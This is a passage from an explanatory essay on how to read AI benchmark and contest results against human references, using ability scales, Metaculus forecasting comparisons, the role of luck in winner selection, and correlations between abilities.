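The models' estimates were much worse on TIMSS, a school test used in many countries. Errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the real results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so by this measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. The real task is also harder than the one the researchers tested, because each subgroup was part of the sample the model had to predict, whereas most of the world's population has never taken any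 of these tests.

The levels were unevenly spaced. The estimated base was about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, so level 3 corresponds to one person in 4,900 for attention but one in about 130 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions that the rubric rated harder were barely more difficult for people. Romero and colleagues suggest redrawing some levels. They also warn that the models used for the estimates have Western biases, and that errors grew with cultural distance.

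These scales would be useful for checking claims of "human-level" ability because they rate each ability separately. After calibration, current models' knowledge ranked higher against people than their other abilities did. The scales would be less useful for interpreting a contest win. One in 100,000 people worldwide is about 80,000 people, far more than have ever won gold at the IMO, and questions from school tests can't distinguish well among people at that level.

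### First place and average skill

A contest with many entrants raises a separate problem, because the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. In September AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that it was the first time an AI had won.

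Over roughly the same months, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots on the same questions. For a question with a fixed set of answers, it scored the teams by

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability each team had given to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26, slightly in the professionals' favour. If the professionals had given an event a 70% chance, a score of −0.26 would mean the bots had given it 69.8%. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time, so the result was a statistical tie.

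A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, equivalent to the bots giving 57% where the professionals gave 70%. The teams may still differ despite the tie, because the 95% confidence interval around the spring 2026 average of −1.25 ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots' typical probability for what happened could therefore have been anywhere from 5% lower than the professionals' to 2% higher, in relative terms.

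When Wilson ranked the professionals and bots as individuals, people took the top four places and six of the top ten. This looks like the reverse of the Cup result, but both are compatible with the best people and the best bots being about equally good. Luck then decides who comes first, and the number of serious entrants on each side matters a great deal. Suppose 100 equally skilled forecasters enter a contest and 20 of them are AI systems. An AI wins 20% of the time, and AI systems take both of the top places

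20/100 × 19/99 ≈ 4%

of the time. If half the entrants are AI systems, the second figure rises to 25%. The same result would be much stronger evidence of superior AI skill in the first contest than in the second.

Choosing the best of many entrants also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose all the forecasters are equally skilled, and luck shifts each one's total with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of ten will finish about 15 points above its true level, and the best of 274 about 28 points above. A winner will therefore probably score lower next time, even if its skill has not changed.

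In spring, Metaculus picked its ten bots by their scores on 198 other questions, so any luck on those questions should not have carried over to the ones the bots shared with the professionals. The tie still applies only to the best AI forecasters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, shows how a reference group can go out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human results dated from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, while superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest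 in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus comparison partly answers it, because the professionals forecast the same new questions as the bots and, at least in spring, could read and discuss one another's forecasts.

Good Judgment's other objection, that AI systems may largely be repeating market prices, is harder to answer. On ForecastBench, forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based sources. A forecaster that repeats market prices can score very well on questions that have a market and still be of little use on other questions.

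### Whether abilities rise together

A placing is better evidence of wider ability if abilities are correlated. If scores follow a bell curve, we can use the correlations reported earlier to calculate the chance that an entrant two standard deviations above average on one test is also above average on another.

| Correlation | Chance of being above average on the other test |
|---|---|
| 0.24 (chess and cognitive ability, people) | 69% |
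| 0.56 (language models, earlier study) | 91% |
| 0.73 (language models, Ilić and Gignac) | 98% |

A model's excellent score is therefore good evidence that it is better than the average model at other things too, but its abilities can still be very uneven by human standards. For example, three models could be at the 40th, 70th and 99th human percentiles in mathematics, and at the 10th, 20th and 30th in law. They rank in the same order in both subjects, yet the model that is best at mathematics is still worse at law than most people in the reference group.

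Real models have had uneven abilities of this kind. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems but still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. A human gold medallist would not be expected to have trouble counting objects. These examples describe the models of early 2026, and later ones may have improved.

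Forecasting offers a recent example of inferring one ability from another. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontiers of knowledge. He dropped that objection once models could solve important open mathematics problems. By then he was working with Preseen, and AI agents held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup. The Cup standings were more direct evidence about forecasting than the mathematics was, though the mathematics did undermine one of his reasons for doubt.

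In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, but think the pace of those effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

Correlations between benchmarks are weak evidence against a large gap between models' abilities on checkable and open-ended tasks. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can mark, so a high correlation between two of them mainly shows that models that do well on one kind of checkable task also do well on another. Models could be much worse at open-ended tasks without affecting the correlation.

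Direct evidence of the gap between passing automatic checks and doing work that experts accept is thin. When maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for METR, their approval rate was 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests, but this result covers only one kind of work and models that are now old. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would need to measure both sides of it repeatedly. Open-ended work is expensive to judge and experts disagree about it, so slow progress there can be hard to tell apart from poor measurement. OpenAI's claim that its olympiad methods will also help with tasks that are hard to verify implies that the gap will narrow, but whether it will is still an open question.

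### Questions to ask of a new placing

The result of the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup is useful to practise on because its wider meaning is still unsettled. Alexander (2026) claims in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question.

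| Question | Answer for the summer Cup |
|---|---|
| Did someone build the system for this contest? | Partly. Alexander says the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems from start-ups, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. |
| Could it have known the answers? | No, because the events had not happened. It could have used other people's published forecasts. |
| Who were the human contestants? | Anyone could enter. In spring, only a few dozen people answered most of the questions. |
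| How much could luck have mattered? | A great deal, with so few questions and so many entrants. The matched comparison ended in a tie. |
| Did the problems leave room to do better? | Yes. Better probabilities earn more points, so the best forecasters do not all reach the same maximum. |
| Does the predicted field have checkable tasks? | Yes for traditional questions, but less so for others. |
| Would the result have been likely even if the wider claim were false? | Yes. A system that was good only at traditional questions could also have won. |

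Given these answers, the Cup supports Alexander's claim that AI equals the best people on traditional questions. The matched comparison supports it more strongly, but neither result shows that AI beats the best people.

The Cup is much weaker evidence about conditional questions, which come first on Alexander's list of remaining challenges. One of his examples is how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast. If they win, the market's behavior can be observed, but not what it would have done if they had lost. A business or government choosing between two policies needs this kind of forecast.

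Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that AI will match the best people on conditional questions within five years. They might give AI systems a 60% chance of taking the top two places in the Cup if AI is going to reach that level in time, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so AI systems taking the top two places should raise the observer's probability only from 50% to about 55%.

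Alexander also predicted that general-purpose models would match the best human forecasters on traditional questions by the end of 2026. A comparison like Wilson's could test this if Metaculus entered the models without the start-ups' forecasting tools.
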